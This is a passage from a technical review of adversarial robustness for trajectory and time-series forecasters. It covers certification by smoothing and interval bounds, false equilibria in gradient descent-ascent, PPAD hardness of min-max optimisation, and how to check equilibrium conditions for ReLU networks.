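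The 4-metre safety distance is generous, however. If a pedestrian walks at 1.4 metres per second and the forecast has them standing still, the average error over 4.8 seconds is 3.6 metres, which still passes. The guarantee is also weaker than "all possible forecasts" suggests. It ensures that at least half of the noisy copies pass, where a copy passes if Zhang and colleagues are statistically confident that at least 99% of its forecasts are safe. The one forecast a car acts on could still be unsafe.

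Their calculation requires knowing the true future path, so it can be used to test a predictor before installation but not to give warnings on the road. Bahari and colleagues can compute their region in real time if the predictor gives a single forecast. If it gives several, they certify the one closest to the true path, so they also need to know that path.

### Passing intervals through a network

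Bound propagation certifies the original predictor without noise or sampling. It starts with an interval for each measurement and computes, layer by layer, an interval that must contain each unit's output.

Suppose a predictor reads two measurements, both recorded as 1 and each wrong by at most 0.1. It has two ReLU units,

h₁ = max(0, s₁ + s₂) and h₂ = max(0, s₁ − s₂ + 1),

and forecasts ŷ = h₁ − h₂. Both measurements lie between 0.9 and 1.1, so h₁ lies between 1.8 and 2.2 and h₂ between 0.8 and 1.2. The lowest possible forecast is therefore no less than 1.8 − 1.2 = 0.6, and the highest no more than 2.2 − 0.8 = 1.4.

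This bound is certain, but it is twice as wide as necessary. Both units are active throughout, so the forecast is 2s₂ − 1, which stays between 0.8 and 1.2. The method does not account for both units reading the same s₁. For the forecast to reach 0.6, s₁ would have to be 0.9 for the first unit and 1.1 for the second.

Such errors accumulate with depth, and also from step to step in the many forecasters that feed each forecast back in to produce the next. If every step made the interval 10% too wide, it would be about ten times too wide after 24 steps. Tighter methods track how units depend on each other, but need more computation. Bahari and colleagues say that certification by layer-by-layer approximation or exact optimisation can't scale to common networks, and Yoon and colleagues say that controlling a network's sensitivity directly has worked only for moderate sizes. Both groups are describing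 earlier research, and neither measured how these methods perform on forecasters. Linear forecasters avoid this difficulty because the largest singular value gives the exact worst movement.

### Loose bounds, small radii and real sensor faults

A bound that puts more than half of pedestrians' paths at risk of collision could make a car brake constantly. Supporters can reply that a loose bound is still useful where it is small enough to act on, and that the car can drive cautiously elsewhere. This works only if the bound is small in most ordinary situations, and a collision rate near 50% suggests it currently isn't.

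The radii are small too. The 0.1 metres that Bahari and colleagues certify applies to the whole history, so if all nine positions shift by the same distance, each can move only 3.3 centimetres. More noise allows a larger radius but blurs the history. In the limit, a smoothed predictor gives the same forecast for every pedestrian, which makes it immune to attack but useless to a car. A limit on how far the forecast can move is therefore informative only alongside the forecast's error on clean data. Adding the two gives an upper bound on the error under attack.

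Schumann and colleagues tested smoothing without computing certificates and found that its effect on accuracy varied widely. On the roundabout recordings, they added noise to a car's control inputs both in training and at prediction time. This cut Trajectron++'s average error under the 0.25-metre attack by about 90%, to 0.487 metres, but more than tripled its error on clean histories, to 0.376 metres. When they added more of the same noise, but only at prediction time, the error under attack rose to 10.604 metres, twice the error with no defence. A small amount of control noise at prediction time alone improved the other predictor, ADAPT, on both clean and attacked histories.

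A more basic objection is that a ball of small perturbations is a poor model of how sensors fail. Over 84 hourly meter readings, a ball of radius R allows a single spike of size R but a constant bias of only about R/9. A miscalibrated meter's bias can easily exceed that, and the history from a meter that stops reporting falls far outside the ball. Sinha and colleagues' average budget accommodates such failures better because it allows a few histories to change greatly.

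Another option is to change the coordinates. Yoon and colleagues point out that their proof still works after an invertible change of representation, for example from readings to frequencies. Adding noise to control inputs would then certify the tracks produced by small changes in steering and acceleration, which are closer to how cars move than independent shifts in position. Yoon and colleagues also treat a larger fault, a new reading that is wrong by up to a factor of ten. They add noise to the readings and forecasts that follow the original history, and their bound grows with the gap between the new reading and the earlier forecast of it. In many of their tests, the added noise kept later forecasts more consistent when the new reading was far off.

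## Does gradient training reach an equilibrium?

Whether a predictor is at an equilibrium depends on where training stopped, unlike a certificate, which holds however training ended. Gradient descent-ascent can stop wherever both gradients are zero, and the one-dimensional game with λ = 0.5 has two such points. One is the saddle point at w = 5/9, v = −1. The other, at w = 0.9, v = 0, is a false equilibrium because the adversary could gain by moving in either direction.

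### A false equilibrium that attracts training

Write Δw and Δv for small distances from the false equilibrium. If both players take a gradient step of size η at the same time, the distances change by approximately

η(−2Δw − 1.8Δv) for the predictor

η(1.8Δw + 0.62Δv) for the adversary.

The coefficients form a matrix with rows (−2, −1.8) and (1.8, 0.62). Its trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) is −1.38, and its determinant is 2. When a two-by-two matrix has a negative trace and a positive determinant, small steps shrink the distances to zero. Training that starts near the false equilibrium therefore spirals into it.

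The adversary's own curvature, +0.62, pushes it away from v = 0, but the predictor's reaction pulls it back. When the adversary raises v, the predictor lowers w, which reduces the slope the adversary is climbing. With η = 0.1 and a start at w = 0.9, v = 0.2, w falls to about 0.77 and the perturbation shrinks. After 20 steps, w = 0.87 and v = −0.01. If w had stayed at 0.9, v would have moved away from 0 without limit.

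Training can also converge to the true saddle point, where the matrix has rows (0, 1.8) and (−1.8, −0.38), with trace −0.38 and determinant 3.24. The starting point therefore determines which of the two points training converges to. A predictor trained on clean data starts at w = 0.9, and an adversary whose first perturbations are small starts near v = 0, so training begins near the false equilibrium. The lane-change researchers also trained their predictor on clean histories first, but this one-dimensional illustration does not show that their networks stopped at a false equilibrium.

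Convergence also depends on the step size and on whether the players update simultaneously or take turns. The table gives the step sizes at which training that starts near each point converges to it.

| Updates | False equilibrium (0.9, 0) | Saddle point (5/9, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Both players at once | below 0.69 | below 0.12 |
| Predictor first, then adversary | below 0.69 | below 1.0 |

When the predictor and adversary update simultaneously with a step size of 0.2, the false equilibrium is the only attractor. Alternating updates, as used in the lane-change training, make the saddle point much easier to reach but do not remove the false equilibrium.

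A faster adversary can keep training from settling at the false equilibrium. If the adversary's step is τ times the predictor's, the second row of the matrix is multiplied by τ and the trace becomes −2 + 0.62τ. The trace is positive once τ exceeds about 3.2, and the false equilibrium then repels training. The saddle point still attracts training at every τ if the steps are small enough.

We cannot tell from the matrix where training goes after it leaves the false equilibrium. If the adversary adapts fast enough to always play its best response, the predictor does gradient descent on its worst-case cost R and converges to a weight of 5/9 from any starting weight between −0.707 and 0.707. But the clean-data weight of 0.9 is outside that range, and the adversary has no finite best response there.

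### Which points attract training

*On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games* shows that, in games in general, gradient training can be attracted to points that are not equilibria, and some equilibria do not attract it. In a zero-sum game, every strict local Nash equilibrium does attract training if the steps are small, so only the first result is a problem for the forecasting game, where training may settle at a point that is not an equilibrium.

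*On Finding Local Nash Equilibria (and Only Local Nash Equilibria)* (Mazumdar, Jordan and Sastry, 2019) describes when a false equilibrium attracts gradient training. Suppose each player has one weight. One player's curvature has the right sign and magnitude a, the other's has the wrong sign and magnitude b, and the mixed derivative is c. The point attracts training if b < a and c² > ab. Both conditions hold in the example above, where a = 2, b = 0.62 and c = 1.8. The second condition is easier to meet when the players interact strongly, as they do in a forecasting game, because the predictor reads the adversary's output.

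Sometimes the predictor is the player who could gain by moving. Chasnov, Calderone and colleagues (2020), in *Stability of Gradient Learning Dynamics in Continuous Games*, give a four-variable example that contains the smaller game

−½x² + 7xy − 2y²,

where one player chooses x to minimise and the other chooses y to maximise. At (0, 0) the minimiser could lower the cost by moving x either way. The training matrix has rows (1, −7) and (7, −4), with trace −3 and determinant 45, so the point attracts anyway.

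Speeding up the maximiser does not help here, because the trace becomes 1 − 4τ, which is more negative for larger τ. The point stops attracting only if the maximiser is less than a quarter as fast as the minimiser. Making the adversary faster can therefore remove the false equilibria where the adversary could gain, but not those where the predictor could gain.

This happens because a very fast adversary changes which points attract training. In the notation used for local minimax points, when the predictor moves by Δθ, the adversary immediately settles at D⁻¹BᵀΔθ, so the predictor's effective curvature is A + B D⁻¹ Bᵀ instead of A. Training is attracted to points where this matrix and D are both positive definite, which is exactly the strict test for a local minimax point. In the smaller game, D = 4 and A + B D⁻¹ Bᵀ = −1 + 49/4 = 11.25, so (0, 0) meets the test. Unequal speeds are therefore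 suitable when the predictor is treated as the first mover, but they do not guarantee a local Nash equilibrium.

Training may also never settle. When a single network minimises a smooth loss, small enough gradient steps lower that loss until the gradient is zero. In the game, the predictor's step lowers J and the adversary's raises it, so there may be no quantity that falls throughout training. *On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games* points out that the players can then cycle.

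### Removing the false equilibria

Mazumdar, Jordan and Sastry propose a method whose only attracting stationary points are strict local Nash equilibria. It cancels the interaction between the players that would otherwise stabilise stationary points that are not Nash equilibria.

Let z contain both players' weights, and let

g(z) = (∂J/∂θ, −∂J/∂φ),

so that ordinary gradient descent-ascent moves z along −g. Let M be the matrix of derivatives of g. At a stationary point it is the matrix [A, B; −Bᵀ, D] from the discussion of strict equilibria. If M is invertible, the method replaces g near that point with approximately

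½(g + MᵀM⁻¹g).

At a small displacement Δz from the stationary point, g is about MΔz, so MᵀM⁻¹g is about MᵀΔz. The average of the two is ½(M + Mᵀ)Δz. The mixed derivatives have opposite signs in M and Mᵀ, so they cancel and leave AΔθ for the predictor and DΔφ for the adversary. The point attracts only if A and D are both positive definite, which is the strict test for a local Nash equilibrium. Near the false equilibrium (0.9, 0), the predictor still moves back toward the point, but the adversary now moves away from it.

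The full formula also has to work away from stationary points, where M may not be invertible. It uses

½(g + Mᵀ(MᵀM + κI)⁻¹Mᵀg),

where κ is a small number that depends on z and is zero only where g is zero. Inverting such a matrix for real networks would be impractical, since a million weights give it a trillion entries. Mazumdar and colleagues avoid this with an auxiliary vector q and two updates:

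z ← z − (α/2)(g + Mᵀq)

q ← q − β(MᵀMq − Mᵀg + κq).

The step β is much larger than α, so q approaches the solution of the matrix problem before z has moved far. Each update needs only products of M or Mᵀ with a vector, which a program can compute without storing M. Each step therefore takes an amount of computation comparable to other methods that use second derivatives, though more than a plain gradient step.

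Mazumdar and colleagues prove that, if the weights stay bounded, this two-speed procedure follows the intended path ever more closely as the steps shrink. The proof requires that the cost has three continuous derivatives, that the cost and its gradient change at bounded rates, and that no eigenvalue of M has real part zero at any stationary point. Networks with ReLU units and controllers whose actions reach hard limits do not meet the smoothness condition.

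The guarantee rules out false equilibria as attracting points but does not ensure that training converges. Mazumdar and colleagues acknowledge that their method can enter a cycle away from the equilibria, and that it may diverge if the game has no equilibrium or if it starts too far from one. Divergence therefore does not prove that the game has no equilibrium.

The theorem also does not cover the one-dimensional game at λ = 0.5, where the saddle point is not strict because the predictor's curvature is zero. Ordinary training reaches this point only because the interaction between the players pulls w towards it. Once the method cancels that interaction, nothing pulls w towards 5/9 to first order. Adding 0.01w² to the cost would make the equilibrium strict, so the theorem would apply, but w would be pulled in at a rate of only 0.02, about a tenth of the rate at which ordinary small-step training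 converges there.

In a two-variable test with three local Nash equilibria and one false attracting point, ordinary gradient descent-ascent reached all four points, depending on where it started. The new method reached only the equilibria. Its two-speed version at first circled near the false point and left once q had caught up. Mazumdar and colleagues also trained a small generative adversarial network, in which one network produces artificial data and the other is trained to distinguish them from real data, which here formed eight clusters. In the run they show, ordinary training soon produced only some of the clusters, while the new method recovered all eight. This result is encouraging, but the networks had only 16 units in each hidden layer.

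They warn against judging such methods by speed, because a competing method may converge quickly to a false equilibrium. The same warning applies to the lane-change study, whose researchers counted convergence as evidence of a local Nash equilibrium, although training can also converge to a false one.

### More accurate steps

Some failures come from steps that are too large rather than from the game itself. *Domain Adversarial Training*, by Acuna, Law and colleagues (2022), studies networks that learn features common to two sets of data while an opposing network tries to tell the sets apart. The paper proves that gradient descent can lose its guarantee of converging to a local Nash equilibrium when the learning rate exceeds a limit. It proposes using a Runge–Kutta method instead, which evaluates the gradient at several points before each step and so follows more accurately the path that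 very small steps would take. In the experiments, this method improved performance by up to 3.5% with less than half the training iterations.

The saddle point of the one-dimensional game shows why this can work. With simultaneous updates and a step size of 0.2, ordinary gradient descent-ascent moves about 2.6% further from the saddle point on each step, averaged over the spiral. A second-order Runge–Kutta method takes a trial step, computes the gradient again there, and then steps from the original point along the average of the two gradients. With the same step size, this method shrinks the distance by about 3.8% per step. But gradient descent-ascent with very small steps also leads to the false equilibrium, so following its path more accurately does not remove that equilibrium.

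### When the players move too far

Balcan and colleagues use a linear game to show that alternating best responses can fail to reach an equilibrium even when it is unique. They treat standard adversarial training as alternating best responses, with the classifier training fully on the perturbed examples before the adversary moves again.

The classifier is linear and predicts a label y of +1 or −1 from the sign of wᵀx. Its loss on one example is max(0, 1 − y wᵀx) plus a penalty on the squared size of w. Given the label, the features are independent and feature i has mean yμᵢ. The adversary may shift each feature by up to ε. A feature is robust if |μᵢ| > ε, because the adversary then cannot reverse its average relation to the label. Otherwise, it is non-robust.

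If a feature has a positive weight, the worst perturbation lowers it by ε when the label y is +1 and raises it by ε when y is −1. With ε = 0.02, a non-robust feature with mean 0.01y then has mean −0.01y, so on average it has the opposite sign to the label. Training then makes its weight negative or zero. If the weight is negative, the adversary reverses its shift, the mean becomes 0.03y, and training makes the weight positive again.

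Balcan and colleagues prove that no non-robust feature can keep a nonzero weight of the same sign for two rounds in a row. Training could still converge if these weights shrank to zero, so they also show that, with enough non-robust features and a heavy enough penalty on the weights, the classifier keeps at least a minimum amount of weight on the non-robust features. This part of the proof assumes that ε is more than twice the mean of each non-robust feature. Under these conditions, training never converges.

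At the equilibrium, the adversary shifts each non-robust feature by exactly −yμᵢ, which is less than the full ε it is allowed. This makes the feature's mean zero for both labels, so the feature no longer helps the classifier. The adversary shifts the robust features by the full ε. The best classifier then gives the non-robust features zero weight, so the adversary gains nothing by shifting them further. Balcan and colleagues prove that every equilibrium has this same classifier, though the adversary's strategy may differ.

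The adversary that erases the history in the one-dimensional game plays a similar role, since it removes the information the predictor would otherwise use. In both games, the other player can exploit an adversary that always responds with its strongest attack.

Alternating best responses can fail in forecasting too, even when the game has a strict saddle point. The one-dimensional game with λ = 1 has its saddle point at (0.9, 0). If the predictor starts at w = 0.91, the adversary's best response is v = 0.053, and the predictor replies with w = 0.855. The adversary then chooses v = −0.144, and the predictor moves to w = 1.05. Above w = 1 the adversary can raise the objective without limit, so it has no best response and the process stops after two rounds. Small gradient steps from the same start converge to the saddle point. Alternating best responses would converge from points near the saddle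 point only if λ were above 1.62.

#### Recomputing the attack as the weights change

The worst perturbation of a linear classifier has a simple formula, so the trainer can insert it into the loss and minimise

average of max(0, 1 − y wᵀx + ε‖w‖₁) + (penalty on w),

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. Balcan and colleagues call this optimal adversarial training. The classifier now takes account of how the attack will change when it changes its weights, as a first mover should. They prove that it ends with zero weight on every non-robust feature.

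One experiment compared standard and optimal adversarial training on artificial data. The data had one robust feature that matched the label y 70% of the time, and about 2,000 non-robust features with mean 0.01y and standard deviation 0.01. The attack limit was 0.02. Standard adversarial training classified every test example correctly without an attack and none correctly under attack. Optimal adversarial training classified 70% correctly in both cases.

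Those numbers follow from the design. The average of 2,000 such features has a standard deviation of 0.01/√2,000, so its mean is about 45 standard deviations from zero and its sign predicts the label almost without error. An attack that moves every feature by 0.02 shifts that mean equally far to the other side of zero, so the prediction is almost always wrong. A predictor that uses only the robust feature can reach at most 70% accuracy.

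Balcan and colleagues also trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Each round had five gradient steps, and the attack could change every pixel by up to a quarter of its range. After ten rounds, the classifier trained with optimal adversarial training was about 80% accurate under attack, and the one trained with the standard method was about 20% accurate. The standard method's weights also continued to change almost three times as much from round to round as those from optimal adversarial training.

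With only one gradient step per round, the two methods performed about equally well, which surprised the researchers. Adding a second step lowered the standard method's accuracy under attack by about ten percentage points, and a third lowered it by almost twenty. Danskin's theorem may explain why. Except at weights where several attacks tie, the first gradient step on freshly attacked examples is a gradient descent step on the worst-case loss. Later steps use attacks computed for the classifier's earlier weights.

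A forecaster can avoid this problem by recomputing the attack before every step, as standard adversarial training of neural networks usually does. The proof of non-convergence therefore matters mainly for schemes that fully retrain the predictor against each new adversary, such as the one Haldar and Song propose.

### Why no general method is likely to be fast

Results in complexity theory suggest that no algorithm can find even a stationary point for every smooth game within a running time that grows polynomially with both the number of weights and the precision required.

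The results use a class of problems called PPAD. Its standard problem, End-of-the-Line, concerns a directed graph in which each node has at most one arrow coming in and one going out. Two short programs compute the node before and the node after any given node. The solver knows one node where a line starts and must find another node where a line starts or ends. One must exist, because the graph is finite and the known line cannot revisit a node, so it must end somewhere. But the graph may have 2¹⁰⁰ nodes, or about 10³⁰, and following the line one arrow at a time could take nearly that many steps.

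PPAD contains every problem that can be translated efficiently into End-of-the-Line. A problem is PPAD-hard if End-of-the-Line can be translated efficiently into it, so a fast method for any PPAD-hard problem would give a fast method for every problem in PPAD. Computing a Nash equilibrium of a finite game is a well-known PPAD-hard problem. Most researchers believe that PPAD contains problems without polynomial-time algorithms, but nobody has proved it.

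#### From shared constraints to separate ones

Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis proved the first hardness result for games like these. It applies when one player's choice limits what the other may choose, as Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues explain in *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (2024). Bernasconi and colleagues' simpler proof shows that the problem remains PPAD-hard even if the objective function is quadratic in one player's choice and linear in the other's.

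A forecasting game can have constraints of this kind, as with Anand and Pappas's prediction-error detector. But in the usual game with a penalty on perturbations, each player chooses its weights from its own fixed set, so the earlier result does not apply.

Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026) settled that case in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*. They prove that finding an approximate stationary point is PPAD-hard even when each player's variables can take any values between 0 and 1. Stationary points here include boundary points where a player's gradient is nonzero but directed outside the permitted range.

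This was hard to prove because the usual method makes one player imitate the other. In a zero-sum game, if one player gains by matching its opponent, the opponent gains by avoiding the match. Bernasconi and Castiglioni instead build a cost function from two PPAD-hard problems. The first is a circuit whose gates the players' variables are meant to reproduce. Wherever the variables fail to reproduce a gate, their values give a solution to the second problem. Any algorithm that finds a stationary point therefore solves one of the two.

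The problem is also hard for cost functions simpler than this one, which looks far more complicated than a forecast error. Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026) show in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials* that it remains PPAD-hard for quadratic costs, even when no variable is squared and each appears in at most three terms. They convert the circuit into polynomials by giving its early stages much larger coefficients than its later ones, so the later stages cannot disturb the values already computed.

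*The Complexity of Symmetric Equilibria in Min-Max Optimization and Team Zero-Sum Games*, by Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2025), proves that finding a stationary point with equal choices is PPAD-hard in symmetric games, where swapping the players' choices only reverses the sign of the objective. If both players start with the same choice and use the same algorithm, their choices stay equal, so no such method can efficiently find a stationary point in every symmetric game unless all PPAD problems can be solved efficiently. A predictor and an adversary have different tasks and networks, so this result does not apply to them directly, but it suggests why cycles are so common in two-player training.

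#### What hardness means for one training run

These theorems concern the worst case over a class of games, so they do not imply that a particular predictor and adversary will fail to converge. The lane-change game might be easy, as many instances of hard problems are. Computing the two gradients shows whether a training run has reached an approximate stationary point.

The theorems imply that, unless every problem in PPAD can be solved in polynomial time, nobody can prove that an algorithm will find a stationary point of every smooth game in a number of steps polynomial in the size of the game and the precision required. A useful convergence theorem therefore has to rely on some special feature of the game.

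Even a fast algorithm for this problem would not guarantee an equilibrium. It could meet every requirement in these theorems by returning the false equilibrium (0.9, 0), which is a stationary point.

The problem is easier when the cost is concave in the maximiser's choice. Bernasconi and colleagues note that algorithms can then find approximate stationary points in polynomial time, even if the cost is not convex in the minimiser's choice. If the loss is smooth and the adversary chooses each altered history directly, Sinha and colleagues' heavy penalty makes the cost concave in that history. If an attack network produces the histories instead, J is generally not concave in the network's weights, even when it is concave in the altered history. The choice between an attack network and a fresh search therefore affects both how strong the adversary is and how hard the game is to solve.

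### A convergence proof for two wide networks

Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis prove that gradient training can reach a global Nash equilibrium when both players are neural networks. They consider costs of the form

I₁(F) + I₂(F, G) − I₃(G),

where F contains the minimising network's outputs on its data and G the maximising network's outputs on its own. The terms I₁ and I₃ are smooth and strongly convex, meaning that they curve upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction. The coupling I₂ is bilinear, or linear in each output separately. The cost is then strongly convex-concave in the outputs, although not in the weights.

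A player's gradient in the weights could be zero even when the player can still improve, if no small change of the weights moves the network's outputs in a direction that would help. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis rule this out by showing that the smallest singular value of the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights stays above zero. Each player then satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which means that its squared gradient norm is at least a fixed positive multiple of what it could still gain. When both gradients are zero, neither player can gain any more, so every stationary point is a global saddle point.

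Random starting weights make the smallest singular value positive at first, but training could move the weights into a region where it is zero. The proof rules this out by bounding the total distance the weights travel. A combined measure of how much the two players could gain shrinks by a constant factor each round, so the steps shrink too and their lengths have a finite sum. If the networks are wide enough, that sum is smaller than the distance to the region where the singular value is zero, so the players reach the saddle point without entering it. The number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the required precision.

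The theorem has a long list of conditions:

- Each player is a network with one hidden layer and a smooth activation function. ReLU doesn't qualify, but smooth substitutes such as GELU do.
- The starting weights are random draws from normal distributions with sufficiently small variances.
- The data vectors have length 1 and are varied enough to cover the input space.
- The players take turns, with suitable fixed step sizes. The simultaneous version can diverge in games of this kind.
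- The game has a saddle point.
- The number of hidden units grows at least in proportion to n³/d, where n is the number of training examples and d the number of inputs, apart from logarithms and a factor that depends on the curvature of the cost.

The width condition requires very wide networks. In the lane-change study's synthetic experiment, which had 4,000 series of 25 steps, n³/d is 2.56 billion. This figure leaves out the other factors, so the true requirement could be much higher or lower, but it gives an idea of how much the networks in the theorem differ from those that engineers train. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis note that practical networks are usually deep and of fixed width, and describe this as the main gap.

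The form of the loss is a greater obstacle to applying the theorem to forecasting than the network width. The theorem assumes that each network's input data are fixed, but the forecast is f_θ(a_φ(s)), so the predictor f_θ takes its input from the attack network a_φ, and that input changes with φ.

The mismatch appears even with one weight per player. Expanding the squared error in the one-dimensional game gives

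(0.9 − w(1 + v))² = 0.81 − 1.8w(1 + v) + w²(1 + v)².

The middle term is bilinear in w and 1 + v, as the theorem requires. The last term is quadratic in both, so it is neither a bilinear coupling nor a term that depends on only one player's variable. It also gives J an upward curvature of 2w² in the adversary's direction, which creates the false equilibrium when λ is 0.5.

Wider networks would not solve this. The existing theorem's proof relies on every stationary point being a saddle point, but the one-dimensional game has a stationary point that is not an equilibrium at both λ = 1 and λ = 0.5. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis also prove convergence for games where the networks are fixed and the players choose the inputs. Each player in those games chooses the input to its own network, and the outputs are again combined in a bilinear term, so the result does not cover an attack on a history,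 even though the setting resembles one. A convergence theorem for forecasting would have to allow one player to choose the other's input, perhaps by requiring a perturbation penalty large enough to outweigh the curvature that this creates.

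## Can the equilibrium conditions be checked for neural networks?

No convergence theorem covers the game over histories, so anyone who trains a predictor against an adversary has to examine the trained weights. They can check the derivative conditions for a local Nash equilibrium, which are zero gradients and curvature of the right sign for each player. A computer can test each condition only approximately.

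### The size of the gradient

The first step is to compute the gradients ∂J/∂θ and ∂J/∂φ on the full training set and check whether their lengths are below a tolerance. A gradient from a small batch of histories is unreliable here because it varies from batch to batch and can be far from zero even at a stationary point. Computing the full gradients takes one forward and backward pass through the data. They are better evidence of a stationary point than a flat training curve, since J can look flat while one player's gains cancel the other's.

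A tolerance on the gradient's length means little without the scale of the weights. Suppose a predictor with one ReLU unit outputs ŷ = u·max(0, ws) and has to forecast 1 from the history s = 1. While w is positive, its loss is (uw − 1)². Any positive weights with uw = 1.1 give a forecast of 1.1, but the gradient has length 0.30 when w and u are both about 1.05, and 2.0 when w = 10 and u = 0.11. The first pair would meet a tolerance of 1 and the second would not, though they make identical forecasts.

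An engineer can choose a tolerance by estimating how much a player could gain from a short move. If the gradient has length g and the curvature in the player's favour is at most κ, a move of length r gains at most about gr + ½κr². With g = 0.001, κ = 0.01 and r = 0.1, the gain is at most about 0.00015, which the engineer can compare with J.

### Curvature without the full Hessian

The Hessian block of a player with a million weights would take up 4 terabytes in single precision, but the check needs only one eigenvalue from each player's block. For the predictor, it needs the lowest eigenvalue, which is the lowest curvature of J in any direction the predictor can move. For the adversary, it needs the highest eigenvalue.

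Write A for the predictor's block. To multiply A by a vector v, a program computes the gradient, takes its product with v, which is a single number, and differentiates that number with respect to θ. This Hessian-vector product costs a few times as much as a gradient and never builds A. If some component, such as the controller, supplies only first derivatives, the program can subtract two gradients instead:

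Av ≈ [∇J(θ + εv) − ∇J(θ − εv)] / 2ε.

The Lanczos method uses such products to estimate the extreme eigenvalues. It starts with a random vector of length 1, multiplies it by A, removes the part of the result that lies along earlier vectors, and rescales the rest to length 1 to get the next vector. After k rounds, the numbers collected along the way form a k × k matrix whose lowest and highest eigenvalues approximate those of A. A hundred rounds take as much computation as a few hundred full-data gradients per player. The lane-change training ran for about 2,000 iterations on the whole training set, so this check would have added only a fraction of the training computation. Storing the hundred vectors takes 400 megabytes for a million weights.

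The method returns the lowest curvature among the directions it has searched, so apart from rounding error, its estimate of the lowest eigenvalue can be too high but not too low. If the gradient is zero, a clearly negative estimate for the predictor rules out a local equilibrium, and the method also gives a direction in which the predictor can move to reduce its loss. A positive estimate is inconclusive by itself, because the method may not have run long enough to find a direction of negative curvature. If the eigenvalues run from −0.01 to 1,000, for example, it may need a thousand rounds or more to distinguish the lowest from zero.

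An engineer can compute every eigenvalue for a small network. The lane-change predictor reads 160 numbers and outputs 80. With one hidden layer of, say, 64 units, it would have 15,504 weights, and its block would fit in about 1 gigabyte.

### What a small eigenvalue of the wrong sign can mean

If the predictor's lowest eigenvalue comes out as −0.0001, the negative sign may be due to rounding error. Single precision keeps about seven digits, so errors of this size are normal when the highest eigenvalue is 1,000. Repeating the calculation in double precision would show whether the eigenvalue is actually negative.

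Unfinished training can also give the curvature the wrong sign. In the one-unit example with w = u and uw = 1.1, the lowest eigenvalue is −0.2, but it rises to zero when training brings uw to 1. The curvature is therefore not very informative until the gradient is small. The sign might also reverse with a different sample of histories, because J is an average over a finite sample. Measuring the curvature along the same direction on held-out histories tests for this.

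The eigenvalue may instead correspond to a real gain for the player. In the one-dimensional game, the threshold penalty is 0.81. At λ = 0.809, the adversary's curvature at (0.9, 0) is +0.002, and a move of v gains it 0.001v². Doubling the history gains only 0.001, but v is unbounded, so the gain is too. At λ = 0.811, the curvature is −0.002 and the same point is a global saddle point. The eigenvalue measures only the gain from small moves, so the engineer should also move the player progressively further along the corresponding eigenvector and recompute J.

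### The check in the lane-change study

*Robust Forecasting for Robotic Control* checks the derivative conditions after training because Adam does not guarantee a local Nash equilibrium. The first condition is that both gradients are zero. The paper calls the second condition sufficient, but it states only that every local Nash equilibrium satisfies ∂²J/∂θ² ⪰ 0 and ∂²J/∂φ² ⪯ 0. That makes the condition necessary, and points that are not local Nash equilibria can also meet it. For example, if J equals −θ⁴ near θ = 0, its slope and curvature are both zero there, so the predictor's conditions hold, yet the predictor can lower J by moving θ in either direction.

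The check could therefore rule out that training had reached a local equilibrium, but could not confirm it. The paper also reports no gradient norms, eigenvalues or tolerances, so a reader cannot tell how close the final weights came to meeting even the necessary conditions.

Both conditions also assume that J is differentiable at the point being checked, but J isn't differentiable everywhere. The two networks use ReLU units, whose slope jumps when their input crosses zero. Each combination of a hidden unit and a training history creates a surface of kinks in weight space, so 64 units and the 4,000 synthetic series would create 256,000 surfaces. The controller adds more kinks wherever an action or the car's state reaches its limit.

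Standard software for computing derivatives gives no warning at a kink. It usually takes the slope of max(0, x) at x = 0 to be zero. Suppose the true history is 0, the future is −1, and the predictor forecasts max(0, s′) + max(0, −s′), which equals |s′|. With a perturbation penalty of 2, changing the history by v gives a cost of

(|v| + 1)² − 2v².

Moving from v = 0 to v = 0.1 raises the adversary's objective from 1 to 1.19, yet at v = 0 the software returns a slope of 0 and a curvature of −4, as it would at a strict maximum. Training rarely stops exactly at a kink by chance, but an adversary can cause this by erasing the history. The predictor's input is then all zeros, which puts every first-layer unit without a bias at its kink.

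Because of these faults, the claim that the lane-change networks reached a local equilibrium is unsupported, though it could still be true. The measured gains over training with random noise do not depend on that claim.

### Why a ReLU player fails the strict test

Replacing the second condition with the strict one would not rescue the check. Take a hidden unit that is active, meaning that it passes on a signal for some history. It has incoming weights w, a bias b and outgoing weights u, and it contributes u·max(0, w·x + b) to the next layer. For any c > 0,

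(u/c)·max(0, cw·x + cb) = u·max(0, w·x + b).

Multiplying w and b by c and dividing u by c therefore leaves the network's outputs, and so J, unchanged. The same holds for the adversary, because the perturbation penalty depends on the adversary's outputs, not its weights.

Now let c = eᵗ and follow the predictor's weights as t changes. J is constant along this curve, so its second derivative in t is zero. At t = 0 this gives

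dᵀAd + (∂J/∂θ)·q = 0,

where d has the entries (w, b, −u) for this unit, q has the entries (w, b, u), and both are zero for all other weights. At a stationary point ∂J/∂θ = 0, so dᵀAd = 0. The strict condition A ≻ 0 would require dᵀAd > 0, because d is not zero. So no stationary point of a ReLU player with an active hidden unit can meet the strict condition.

Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie (2018), in *Efficiently Testing Local Optimality and Escaping Saddles for ReLU Networks*, prove a matching result for networks with one hidden layer. At any differentiable stationary point of the loss, the Hessian has at least one zero eigenvalue for every hidden unit. With 64 units, at least 64 eigenvalues should be exactly zero, and rounding will probably make some of them negative. A literal test of A ⪰ 0 is then likely to fail even at a true equilibrium. The test needs a tolerance, so the missing tolerances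 in the lane-change paper matter.

An engineer can remove the symmetry without changing the game, for example by fixing the length of (w, b) at 1 for every unit and letting u set the scale. The network can still compute the same functions. In the one-unit example, fixing w = 1 turns the loss into (u − 1)², which has curvature 2 and passes the strict test. Measuring curvature only at right angles to the known flat directions has the same effect. Other flat directions can remain, because some weights don't affect the output when a unit outputs zero for every history or when the predictor reads an erased history.

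Smooth activation functions such as softplus, ln(1 + eˣ), remove both the networks' kinks and the exact scaling symmetry. The exponential linear unit that Sinha and colleagues recommend is not smooth enough for this purpose because its second derivative jumps at zero. Neither function smooths the controller.

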